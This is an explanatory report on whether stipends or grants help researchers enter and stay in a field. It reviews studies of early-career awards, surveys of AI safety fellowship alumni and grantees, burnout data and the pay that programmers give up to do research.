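Myers and Tham emailed a survey to about 132,000 American professors between October 2022 and March 2023 and analysed 4,175 replies. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the amount and length chosen at random. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow them to make, from a list that included taking on riskier projects, working faster and moving in new directions.

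Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, but only those with tenure (a permanent post) became more willing to take risks. Doubling a grant's length raised the share choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured researchers face career reviews too soon for a longer grant to matter. This fits Manso's theory, since a longer grant does little to protect a researcher who could lose their job after a failure.

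Larger grants led professors to expand their existing projects and, if anything, made them less likely to explore new directions. Making a grant 15% to 30% larger or longer, about as much as a funder could realistically do, changed the share of professors choosing any given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design matters more for who applies than for what the winners do.

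Their survey can't settle the argument about freedom, however, because they told everyone that the imaginary grant could fund any research project. They varied its size and length but never compared it with a grant tied to a plan. The answers are also predictions by the 3% of professors who completed the survey, although their grant funding and publication records were similar to those of professors who did not reply.

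In a second exercise, the professors said how much money they would give up for a longer grant. On average, they would give up about $57,000 for an extra year, or 7% of the average grant on offer for a 29% longer period. Scientists' behaviour gives some support to this preference for money over time, since AAMC's *NIH funds more long-term grants* reports that few scientists apply for the NIH's longer awards.

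The $57,000 figure shouldn't be applied to stipends, because the extra year in the survey gave professors longer to spend a fixed sum, and most of them already had a salary. An extra year of a stipend brings another year of income, which is worth far more to someone who has no other job. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) models how academics divide their time. In its simulation, more guaranteed funding leads them to raise less money and spend about 25% more time on research, but this result concerns the quantity of research rather than its quality.

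Two other comparisons suggest that researchers' status matters, though in a different direction from the survey. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study of European Research Council grants. Early-career winners were more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research afterwards, but the grants had no such effect on advanced researchers. In Japan, competitive project funding was associated with more novel work than internal block funding among high-status scientists, but with less novel work among low-status scientists.

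The European study compares a grant with no grant, so it doesn't show that freedom made the winners bolder. The Japanese study is closer to the choice between a stipend and a project grant, because researchers with block funding don't have to persuade a panel to fund each idea. Its results could mean that junior or little-known scientists propose safe projects when they have to compete for money, or that panels fund only the safest proposals from people they don't know. Either way, newcomers have more to gain than established scientists from not having to compete.

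## Does an early award keep a researcher in the field?

Critics of the Howard Hughes study could reply that the winners were better scientists to begin with. Researchers can largely avoid that objection when a funder scores its applications and funds them from the highest score down until the money runs out. Suppose 100 people apply, there is money for 20, and the lowest-scoring winner gets 81.2 while the highest-scoring loser gets 81.1. A different reviewer could easily have reversed their order. One such pair shows little, but over hundreds of pairs the narrow winners and narrow losers should be nearly alike on average, much as if the funder had chosen between them at random. If their careers then differ, the award is probably the reason.

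Researchers can check this near-miss method, which statisticians call regression discontinuity, by comparing neighbours elsewhere in the ranking. The 10th and 11th applicants, for example, both won, so their later outcomes should not differ in the same way. The results apply only to people near the cutoff, who may respond to an award differently from clearly strong or weak applicants. The method also works badly where a funder's staff often overrule the scores, since they may know things about the applicants that the scores leave out.

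### Narrow winners and losers in the Netherlands

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) applies the method to the Veni, a €250,000 grant that recent PhDs in the Netherlands apply for by submitting proposals. The "Matthew effect" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of early success to bring more success. The table compares applicants one or two places above the funding line with those the same distance below it.

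| | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next grant, in mid-career | 40% | 59% |
| Won it | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more than the narrow losers from competitions after the Veni. But narrowly winning had no detectable effect on their publications, citations or h-index, a measure that combines the two.

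It is less clear that the grant kept anyone in research. Bol and colleagues found that the losers applied for grants less often, but not because they had left academia or moved abroad.

Winners must also have taken some jobs and grants that would otherwise have gone to other researchers. A university that needs one professor will appoint one regardless of who won a Veni, and the budget for mid-career grants doesn't grow when more people apply. An early award can therefore change who succeeds without changing how many people work in the field. A funder that wants a field to grow can't measure the award's effect just by adding up the winners' gains.

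*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) found that among British medical researchers, an early award led to more research income later but made no overall difference to other academic outcomes. But women who won improved their citations and influence compared with women who lost.

### Who leaves after losing

The effect on staying is larger in American data. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares 561 scientists who narrowly won an R01, the NIH's standard project grant, with 623 who narrowly missed one. All of them applied between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first application to the NIH. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of eleven measures, including past papers, citations and institutional reputation.

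A year later, the share of scientists still active was 11 percentage points lower among those who had narrowly missed an award. The gap was about 12 points in the seventh year, then narrowed. Wang and colleagues used the near-miss method to estimate that one narrow loss gave a scientist a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years.

"Active" means later applying for or receiving NIH money. A scientist who moved to a drug company or a foreign university would count as having left, even if they were still doing research. These applicants were also ready to run their own laboratories, in many cases after a decade or more of training, so they had far more invested in their field than someone with six months of self-study. Even so, one narrow rejection led some of them to stop seeking NIH money altogether.

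Awards also seem to help at the postdoctoral stage. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, studied people who applied for an NIH postdoctoral fellowship between 1996 and 2008, a group of 14,276 according to NBER's *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018). A fellowship raised an applicant's chance of later winning any NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and of winning an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 points. That is one additional R01 holder for roughly every 16 to 22 fellowships.

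Heggeness and colleagues matched winners with losers who had similar scores and backgrounds. They did not use the near-miss method, because NIH institutes often skip a well-scored application in favour of one that better suits their priorities. Matching leaves more room than the near-miss method for hidden differences between winners and losers, particularly if staff were good at spotting future investigators.

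The same problem affects an earlier study of these fellowships, *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011). It used all applications from 1980 to 2000 and found that a fellowship led to about one extra paper over five years, an increase of 20%. But an ordinary regression gave the same answer as comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff, so the result is less likely to depend on exactly where the cutoff fell.

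### Did rejection make the survivors better?

Wang and colleagues' most famous result is that the near misses who stayed published as many papers as the narrow winners, and their papers were more often highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. The gap persisted for the next five years. The near misses' work was also more likely to feed into clinical trials. They did this with about $290,000 less NIH money per person over the first five years. That difference is small compared with an average R01 of $1.3 million, so many of them must have won other NIH grants soon afterwards.

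Even taken at face value, the result doesn't show that a funder would get more good research by rejecting more young scientists. If 12 in 100 near misses leave and the rest are 21% more likely to write a highly cited paper, the group produces about as many such papers as before (0.88 × 1.21 ≈ 1.06). Wang and colleagues also warn against putting obstacles in young scientists' way.

The near misses may also have looked better only because the weaker ones dropped out. Wang and colleagues tested this by deleting narrow winners from the data until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed the winners with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, which raised the remaining winners' hit rate as much as possible. The near misses still did better, so the researchers concluded that selective exit could explain only part of the gap.

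This test is weaker than it looks because it equalises how many people leave each group without making the leavers comparable. In a hypothetical field of 100 winners and 100 losers, half of each group are strong scientists, with 20% of their papers becoming hits, and half are weaker, with 8%. Everyone publishes the same number of papers, and rejection doesn't affect anyone's ability. Thirty winners leave for reasons unrelated to their work, such as family or a job offer. Forty-two losers leave, all of them weaker scientists who see that their work is going badly.

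| | Losers who stay | Winners who stay | Winners after deleting the 12 weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong scientists | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Weaker scientists | 8 | 35 | 23 |
| Share of papers that are hits | 18.3% | 14.0% | 15.2% |

After the correction, the unsuccessful applicants are still 3 points ahead of the award winners, although nobody learned anything from failure. The comparison is still missing the 15 strong winners who left the field.

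Wang and colleagues had a good reply to the idea that talent decided who stayed. If it had, the near misses who stayed should have had better records before the rejection than the winners who stayed, and they did not. But scientists may decide whether to stay based on what happens after the rejection. One whose next paper does well might apply again, while an equally able one whose next paper does badly might give up. Their earlier records would look the same, so comparing those records would not reveal this kind of selection.

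A large replication supports this explanation. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (2025) covers 109,624 applications to fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and Canada. Among applicants near the funding line who later applied again, losers had been cited 6.35 times as often as the average for their field in the meantime, compared with 3.90 times for winners. This resembles the American result, but the difference disappeared when the analysis included everyone near the line, whether or not they had applied again.

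One of the study's reviewers noted that the advantage for applicants who lost seemed to come from just one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund. When the researchers looked ten years ahead instead of five, they didn't find the advantage at any of the six.

I think selective exit is now the better explanation, although the replication did not include the NIH, so the original result could still partly reflect something real about American laboratory heads. Wang and colleagues looked for other causes, but changes in the novelty of the near misses' research, their collaborators or their institutions did not explain their success. The near misses did tend to publish more on fashionable topics, yet accounting for this did not shrink the gap. The remaining explanation is effort and determination, which the data do not measure.

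### What the losers did instead

All these studies compare award winners with rejected applicants, who usually sought other support. Heggeness and colleagues explain that rejected postdoctoral applicants often joined a mentor's grant, found a place on a university training grant or applied to a foundation. They see the fellowship's main value as giving researchers the freedom to develop their own project under a mentor.

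The National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship, for American doctoral students, comes closer to a stipend for beginners. It pays for three years of study, and in 2021 it was worth $34,000 a year to the student plus $12,000 a year to the university. Applicants write a two-page research statement instead of the foundation's usual fifteen-page project description. Winners don't have to teach or work on a professor's project for their pay. In *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021), one winner said the award had been key to choosing their own research directions.

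The foundation also publishes a list of runners-up, who receive an honourable mention but no money. Most runners-up support themselves as research or teaching assistants. Graddy-Reed and colleagues compared 3,678 winners and runners-up from 1995 to 2005, matched on details such as field, gender, type of university and whether they had already published. They estimate that the fellowship raised the chance of:

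- finishing the PhD by 2.5 percentage points
- starting in an academic research job by 4.3 points
- starting in a postdoctoral post by 5.7 points.

The award had no significant effect on starting in a tenure-track job, the usual route to a permanent post. About 85% of the whole sample finished their PhDs, so there was limited room to raise the completion rate. Most of the money went to people who would have stayed anyway, as with the Irish artists, most of whom kept working in the arts without a basic income.

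Winners also published more and were cited more. They were more likely than runners-up to write papers with their advisers, although Graddy-Reed and colleagues had worried that freedom would cut students off from the apprenticeship in which they learn to do research. However, one winner whose department did not support their proposal described the experience as isolating. One runner-up was glad to have lost, because having to raise their own money had made them independent.

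The foundation does not publish reviewers' scores, so this is not a true near-miss study, and the winners may have been slightly stronger in ways the matching did not account for. An earlier study by Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that such grants increased research output for men but found no evidence of an effect for women, which does not fit well with the British results.

Other evidence on independence is mixed. *Research independence* (2024), a study of all French doctoral students in science and engineering, found that those whose research was more independent of their supervisor's were more likely to start an academic career, though perhaps the most able students chose to be more independent. In American biomedicine, Blume-Kohout and Adhikari found in 2016 that research assistantships led to research careers more often than fellowships did.

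Of these studies, the doctoral comparison comes closest to comparing free time with assigned work, but its winners gained prestige as well as freedom, and they all still had an adviser and a university. The Veni and the R01 are themselves grants for proposed research. None of the studies gave similar people the same money on different terms, so they can show that an award helps, but not whether an unconditional stipend would help more than a project grant.

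### Time, reputation and encouragement

An award can help a researcher stay in the field by paying for time to work, showing the next funder or employer that somebody thought well of them, and encouraging them to apply again. With a stipend, the funder can remove some of these effects through the way it chooses or announces recipients.

The strongest evidence that awards give researchers useful time comes from postdoctoral and doctoral fellows, who published more. The Dutch and British winners did not publish more, perhaps because the losing applicants had jobs that left them enough time for research. A newcomer who would otherwise work full-time in an unrelated job has more to gain from an award.

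The Dutch figures allow a rough estimate of how much encouragement contributed. Of the narrow losers who applied for a mid-career grant, 25% won one (10 ÷ 40), compared with 44% of the narrow winners who applied (26 ÷ 59). If the winners had applied as often as they did but succeeded at the losers' rate, about 15% of all narrow winners would have won a grant instead of 26%. Extra applications therefore account for about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups, or about 8 if the calculation uses the winners' success rate.

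Reputation could explain the rest of the gap, since reviewers could see who had already won a Veni, but the early grant may also have given winners the time and resources to write a better second proposal. The replication found little sign that reputation mattered. Past winners were more likely than the average applicant to apply again within five years (36% against 29%), but reviewers did not consistently give them higher scores. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, 20% of winners and 18% of losers later received another grant, a difference that could be chance. The researchers tracked applicants only within the same funder, so some losers who seemed to give up may have applied elsewhere.

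An anonymous stipend would still give the recipient time for research, but it wouldn't help their reputation because they couldn't put it on a CV. That may matter more to a newcomer with no publications than to a Dutch PhD with several, because the next funder has little else to judge the newcomer by. The stipend could still encourage the recipient if they knew the funder had chosen them on merit.

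A public lottery would also give winners time, but winning would not be evidence of talent. If applicants had to meet a quality standard before the draw, both winners and losers could usefully mention on their CVs that they had met it. Winners would not get the confidence boost of being chosen on merit, though they might still apply for more grants because they had time to prepare.

Some of these advantages matter less to the field than to the winners, because when two people compete for one job, a better reputation for one lowers the other's chances. But discouragement can harm the field, because a capable person who stops applying may leave it altogether. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which costs a funder almost nothing. One reviewer of the replication remarked that some researchers take a single rejection to mean that the whole agency dislikes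 their work. Someone who met the funder's standard and then lost a lottery would have no reason to think so.

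## How have independent alignment researchers fared on stipends?

Nobody has published a near-miss study of AI safety grants, and no published review of safety grantees or fellowship alumni seems to have used a control group. The reviews rely on web searches, voluntary surveys and LinkedIn profiles. Most of the alumni they traced were still working in the field, but the reviews can't show how many would have been working in it without the support.

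### Early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed 23 grants that the fund made in its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The recipients had at least two years to produce something before the review. Sempere briefly searched Google and two online forums where people in the field often publish, then judged whether each grant had gone as well as expected.

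| Verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 (13%) | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 (13%) | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 (26%) | $287,900 |

By this count, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. Sempere puts the success rate at 30% to 40%, closer to the share of the money that went to successful grants (41%). The rate is 48% if all six unclear grants went badly and 74% if they all went well. Sempere at first leaned towards treating a lack of information as a sign of failure, but after following up found that some of these grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

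The verdicts also depend on one person's expectations, so a small project could count as a success because little was expected of it, while an ambitious one could count as a disappointment even if it led to decent research. Some of the grants also had little to do with research, such as one that paid Robert Miles to make videos about alignment and another that supported a community centre in Moscow. The 48% is therefore a rough score for the fund's early choices and doesn't measure how often a stipend turns a newcomer into a researcher.

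Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did much better than the rest. Sempere suggests that people often show they can do the work by doing it for free, and get paid later. This makes a funder's choices safer, but it favours people who can afford to work unpaid.

The fund grew quickly after these rounds. Bergal and colleagues report that it made 327 grants worth $12.16 million in the sixteen months to April 2023. Fifty-two grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, so an outside reviewer could not fully repeat Sempere's exercise. The fund's managers said they were evaluating past upskilling grants and hoped to publish the results. Their informal checks suggested that the grants often helped people get into useful work faster. The fund does not appear to have published a full evaluation before it closed.

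In the fund's early years, one manager planned to look closely at past grants mainly when the same people applied again. This was a sensible use of limited time, because the findings would help the fund decide whether to support them again. But the fund would have learned least about people who took one grant and then left the field.

### What fellowship alumni do next

MATS, the research fellowship, knows more about what happened to its participants. When advertising its summer 2026 programme, it said that about 80% of its alumni were working in AI safety or security. Elsewhere, it gives a figure of 75% for those who finished before 2026.

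In an earlier MATS survey, from 2024, 49% of the 72 respondents from its first four programmes had jobs or internships in alignment, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. But only 46% of alumni replied. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the share still in alignment would be 36% (0.78 × 0.46). That is very unlikely, but people who are doing well in a field are usually more willing to answer surveys about it.

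*Where do AI safety fellows go?* analyses the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who took part in nine fellowships, including MATS. This avoids the problem of unanswered surveys but has a similar weakness, because the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. The rest don't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. About 80% of the 647 seemed to be working in AI safety, according to a quick classification that relied partly on AI tools and partly on the author's judgement. That figure is probably too high, because someone who has moved to an unrelated job has less reason to mention the fellowship. About 11% did another fellowship afterwards.

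Many MATS alumni have lived on grants for a time. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has said that 63% of past scholars applied for independent research funding right after the programme, to continue their work for four months or more. He described them as effectively self-employed.

The 36 people who continued their research in an extension of the MATS programme from April to July 2024 were in a position similar to that of independent researchers on stipends. To get in, they needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and to secure their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. They set their own direction with little formal structure, but still had some mentoring, though less often than before, and research managers who helped them plan and stay motivated. About half worked from shared offices in London or Berkeley.

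About five months after the extension ended, MATS contacted them again and 18 replied. Six (33%) were doing independent research, four (22%) were in PhD programmes, about three had jobs at established organisations, and three (17%) were unemployed. Most of the 18 were still working on AI safety, 61% of them full-time.

The unemployment figure is worrying, but three people are too few to tell us much. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 39%, and that doesn't account for the half of the cohort that didn't reply. MATS partly blamed itself for not preparing people well enough to leave, but also pointed out that more people want safety jobs than there are jobs. It found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier AI company and then did so, although many had tried.

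The six independent researchers are also hard to classify. Some people want to work this way for years, but MATS reports that several were doing independent research while they looked for a permanent job. A survey that measures only whether people are still in the field would count both groups as successes.

The extension was more clearly successful as a period of research. Nobody dropped out, and about 75% of scholars published a paper, blog post or codebase. Scholars valued having time to finish work they had only begun in the main ten-week programme. About a third fell short of their own goals, a third met them and a third exceeded them. This is good evidence that people can use loosely structured time well, but MATS had already trained these scholars and selected 36 of the 50 who applied.

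### Who would have entered anyway?

MATS asked the scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme what they would have done without it, allowing more than one answer. Of these scholars, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. So for at least some of them, MATS changed how they worked on alignment more than whether they worked on it.

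The consultancy Arb Research tried to count the new entrants from a different programme, AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small teams that work on a project for a few weeks with a mentor. Arb's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* traced 101 attendees from three camps. It found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something since, apart from their camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left 8 people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

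From this, Arb Research estimates that 5% to 10% of participants became safety researchers because of the camp. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb had to use some guesswork to decide whose careers the camp had changed. Still, the estimate is much more careful than a count of alumni in the field. It is also close to the result from Ireland, where the basic income for artists kept about 6 in 100 recipients working in the arts.

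The assessment's middle estimates also put camp spending at $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher, while a year of upskilling on a Long-Term Future Fund grant cost about $53,000. To show that the camp compares well even under assumptions generous to the grants, Arb Research assumed that every upskilling grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field. If only one in ten grants did, the cost would be $530,000 for each new researcher, so $53,000 isn't a reliable estimate of that cost for a funder considering stipends.

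### Three people's experiences

John Wentworth, whose general research grant the Long-Term Future Fund passed to a private funder in 2021, has written one of the most enthusiastic accounts of living on grants. Wentworth left a data science job in late 2018, tried several things for a year, and got a first grant in late 2019. At 29, Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 that year while choosing what to work on. Each application took about a day to write, and an answer usually came within a month or so.

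Wentworth advises newcomers to read widely, form their own view of the field's main problems, and publish posts explaining their strategy before they spend a day writing an application. Wentworth guessed that this preparation would take someone with a similar background a few months, during which applicants have to support themselves. It was also a good time to apply, because the Long-Term Future Fund was complaining that it had too few good projects to fund. The fund later ran short of money.

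Richard Möhn had a harder time. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes Möhn's four years of trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima, in southern Japan, with a bachelor's degree in computer science. After a period of part-time work, Möhn got nine months of funding from Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. The results didn't persuade Christiano to continue the funding, and two funds rejected Möhn's applications for more. Möhn then won a place at AI Safety Camp, which chose Möhn's proposal for one of its teams, but couldn't find money to live on while taking part.

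Möhn mentions gaps in mathematics and machine learning, too few relationships with other researchers, and time lost to dawdling, and doesn't blame the funders. Möhn thought the biggest strategic mistake was trying to produce results and get hired from the start, when two years of studying the basics would have made the later research much faster.

No funder was demanding results in those early years. Möhn pursued them in the hope of getting a job, and a short stipend would have left that incentive in place, so this doesn't clearly support a stipend with no deliverables. Möhn later also expressed regret about jumping between topics instead of building up experience in one, which a mentor might have noticed sooner.

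A third researcher took much less financial risk, starting alignment research in 2019 as a hobby alongside a full-time job and children. After writing about alignment online for about a year, the researcher applied unsuccessfully to the Long-Term Future Fund, but the application got passed around and another funder offered a grant a few months later. The researcher never had a gap in employment, although some people's jobs don't leave them enough energy to do alignment research on the side.

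We can't estimate how often people succeed from these three accounts, because the researchers differed in training, location, timing and luck, and people who quietly gave up rarely write about it. The accounts are more useful for showing what a stipend doesn't provide. Wentworth could explain a research strategy to strangers and enjoyed doing so. Möhn found that research always left doubts about its usefulness, and thought more feedback would have helped.

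### Burnout, and what causes it

Spencer Greenberg, who runs the website ClearerThinking, presented a survey by his team in a podcast that Rodriguez recorded for the careers charity 80,000 Hours in June 2026. The respondents work on AI safety and other problems they consider especially important, such as animal welfare. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged about 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

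According to 80,000 Hours, 59% of respondents had some experience of burnout, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 60% had imposter syndrome (the fear of not being good enough for one's position), and 32% felt lonely or isolated. Just over half said that psychological difficulties had at least moderately hurt their work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, but very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

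The sample is small and includes people outside AI safety. The figures could be too high because people who were struggling may have been keener to answer, or too low because the survey missed people who had already left due to the strain. The 59% is particularly hard to interpret because "burnout" can mean anything from a loss of motivation to being unable to function. The published results also don't separate people on short grants from those with permanent jobs, which is the comparison that matters most here.

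People in the field disagree about the cause. Some blame the subject itself, because it is hard to relax if you believe everyone might die and your work could help prevent it. Therapists told Luisa Rodriguez that some of their clients live in a constant low-level state of emergency and compulsively check the news. On this view, AI safety workers need support from people who understand the subject, and longer contracts would not help them much.

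Others see an ordinary labour market with too few stable jobs. A survey by the journal Nature found that about half of postdocs, who are also often on temporary contracts, had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Critics of this comparison reply that academia has poor pay and too many PhDs, while AI safety has plenty of money. But money for the field doesn't give an individual a secure job. One estimate for 2025 found about 1,100 full-time staff at organisations that identify themselves as working on AI safety. Training programme organisers expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. A fellowship place lasts only a few months, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many newcomers are moving from one temporary position to the next.

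The experience of MATS scholars supports this second explanation. In MATS's survey at the end of the 2024 extension, between 30% and 50% of scholars were worried about funding and stability, and most of those considering independent research were worried about its stability in particular. In the alumni survey, one person said short grants were too stressful, and another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

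Both causes probably contribute. Researchers could learn more by comparing people who work on the same problems under different contracts. If those with permanent jobs were just as burnt out as those on six-month grants, contract length would be a less likely cause. But calmer people might be better at getting permanent jobs, which could skew the comparison. Funders would also need different remedies for the two problems with independent work, since a two-year stipend would reduce worry about money but wouldn't provide colleagues.

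### Should the money go to people or to organisations?

The experience of independent researchers has fed a long-running argument in AI safety about whether funders should support individuals or organisations.

The case for funding individuals starts with the fact that researchers don't agree on the central problems of alignment, or even on how to think about them. Researchers who have to persuade a panel or an employer tend to choose work that the panel or employer already values. Organisations also have their own interests, since universities reward prestigious publications and AI companies need people to make their models more capable. Some people in the field argue that researchers who join AI companies to work on safety often drift into capabilities work, which could make the alignment problem worse.

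Supporters of this view accept that many independent researchers never make meaningful progress, but argue that most of the best work comes from individuals and very small groups. If a few important ideas matter more than hundreds of competent papers, a funder should care about the best results and tolerate a poor average. Howard Hughes investigators produced many more highly cited papers, which fits this argument, but they already had laboratories and excellent records.

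The MATS alumni survey shows little sign of the drift into capabilities work. Only 1 of the 72 respondents was working on capabilities, and two more alumni gave this answer after MATS had closed its analysis. Two of these three people were on the team that trains Anthropic's base models. The true number could be higher, because alumni who had moved into capabilities might have been reluctant to reply, and respondents classified their own work.

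The case for organisations is that research is hard to learn alone. Newcomers often can't tell a promising idea from a bad one, and may spend months on something an experienced colleague would have rejected in an afternoon. Independent researchers must set their own direction, find their own critics and decide when to give up. Organisations most want to hire the people who can do all this well, so those who work alone may often be the least ready for it, apart from a few with unusual ideas that no organisation is pursuing.

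Newcomers seem to value peers and mentors highly. In the alumni survey, 82% said their peers provided much of the value of MATS or were the most valuable part of it, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Almost a third said they would have taken part without a stipend. Similar feedback had earlier led MATS to cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter 2023–24 programme. In a survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to, those on the technical side rated a lack of mentorship as a much bigger barrier than a lack of money (3.3 against 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 5). But people who couldn't afford to try the field probably didn't answer either survey.

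The two sides partly have different people in mind. An experienced researcher with an unpopular idea may need freedom from an employer, while a beginner may need someone to say that the idea won't work. Funders can also combine independence with guidance. Scholars in the MATS extension had their own grants and chose their own direction, but could still get help from a mentor or a research manager. MATS found that research managers were more helpful in the extension than in the main programme, largely because scholars saw less of their mentors and were expected to work more independently.

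Simply comparing the output of independent researchers with that of employees would not settle the argument. Suppose there are 200 newcomers. Half are strong researchers who will each write two good papers, and half are weaker ones who will write half a paper each on average. It makes no difference where they work. Organisations hire 80 of them, and because they are fairly good at spotting talent, 60 of the 80 are strong. The rest work alone. The average number of good papers per person is:

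Employees: (60 × 2 + 20 × 0.5) ÷ 80 ≈ 1.6

Independent researchers: (40 × 2 + 80 × 0.5) ÷ 120 = 1.0

The employees look over 60% more productive, although their employers haven't helped them at all.

Stories of brilliant independent researchers are misleading in the opposite direction, because we hear about the people who succeeded, while those who failed have mostly left the field. Successful people also move between independent work and organisations. For example, MATS alumni have founded organisations such as Apollo Research and Timaeus, and their later work then counts in favour of organisations.

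Adjusting for people's qualifications would help only a little. In an analysis of its own admissions, MATS (2026) found that information from application forms explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Some of the unexplained variation is noise in the ratings, and everyone admitted had already passed a demanding selection. Still, two people who look alike on paper may differ a lot in ways that an employer would notice at an interview but that don't show up in a researcher's data.

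Assigning applicants by lottery to a stipend or a place in an organisation, at the same pay, would rule out selection effects, as it would have done for the artists in New York. The funder would need applicants willing to accept either, and would have to follow all of them, including those who left the field. People might still dispute the results, because the two sides disagree about which research is good. One judge might consider a paper a solid contribution to safety while another considers it capabilities work. The funder would need judges from both sides to agree on how to score the work before anyone saw the results, and to score it without knowing which arrangement had produced it.

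## Where does the comparison with artists and basic-income recipients fail?

A small stipend can replace much of an artist's other work because that work pays badly. In New York, artists in the control group earned about $17 an hour from jobs outside the arts, so $1,000 a month matched their pay for nearly 14 hours of that work a week. The median American software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, or about $65 an hour for a 40-hour week. At that rate, $1,000 a month matches the pay for three and a half hours a week, and few employers would let someone cut their hours by so little.

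### What a programmer gives up

Safety funders pay more than the artists' pilots did. MATS offers $6,400 a month, which would be about $77,000 over a full year, and the Long-Term Future Fund supported Logan Smith at a rate of $80,000 a year. The table shows how pre-tax pay would change for people who left different positions to do research for a year on $80,000.

| Outside option | Yearly pay | Change in pay |
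|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student on a $40,000 stipend | $40,000 | +$40,000 |
| Median American worker | $50,980 | +$29,020 |
| Developer at the 10th percentile | $82,460 | −$2,460 |
| Median developer | $135,980 | −$55,980 |
| Developer at the 90th percentile | $214,670 | −$134,670 |

The student's figure is the most that the Future of Life Institute, a charity, will pay towards a stipend in its fellowship for doctoral students in AI safety, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. People who could work at a leading AI company give up even more pay than most developers do. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, puts the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

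An unconditional stipend also does not reduce the financial cost of leaving a job to do research. A median-paid developer who receives $80,000 has $215,980 that year if they stay in the job and $80,000 if they leave, so a year of research costs them $135,980. If the funder pays only those who do research full-time, as BlueDot does with its Career Transition Grants, the cost falls to $55,980. The unconditional stipend makes the developer better able to afford a year of research, but the conditional grant is a much stronger reason to leave the job. The same is true for artists in principle, although someone giving up shifts at $17 an hour loses far less pay.

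The pilots therefore make an unconditional stipend look better for well-paid programmers than it probably would be. Programmers who would take a large pay cut are likely to be committed, but many have savings and might have moved into safety research without help. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's old rule of thumb of 70% of industry pay, a median developer would also cost about $95,000 a year, nearly as much as eight of New York's artists.

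The evidence from artists applies to people who would give up less income to do research. A student can often move into research without losing income. A career changer who earns $50,000 and has no savings would gain from the stipend, and without it may be unable to afford the months of unpaid reading and writing that John Wentworth recommends before a first application.

In poorer countries, the same sum can replace a whole salary or more. People there also have fewer alternatives. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows. MATS provides them for its American programme but not for London, though some fellows can take part remotely. People can receive a stipend where they already live, but that may be far from anyone who could advise them.

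### Choosing people by promise

Ireland and New York drew recipients by lottery from large pools of eligible artists, so the pilots estimate what the money does for a fairly ordinary applicant. Safety funders try to pick the best applicants, who may do more with free time but are also more likely to find another way into the field.

Suppose a strong applicant has an 80% chance of becoming a safety researcher without a stipend and a 90% chance with one, while a weaker applicant's chance goes from 20% to 40%. The stipend adds 10 percentage points for the strong applicant and 20 for the weaker one. Funding the strong applicant is the better choice only if that person's research would be worth more than twice as much as the weaker applicant's. It might well be, but the pilots provide no evidence either way, because they didn't include any assessment of how good the artists were.

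The artists had also shown that they were already active in the arts, so extra time let them do more of something they knew how to do. A newcomer to AI safety has to spend some of that time learning the field, which makes a stipend look worse for beginners in the short run. But most of the Irish control group stayed in the arts without the money, and a newcomer with no other route into safety research could gain more from a stipend than those artists could.

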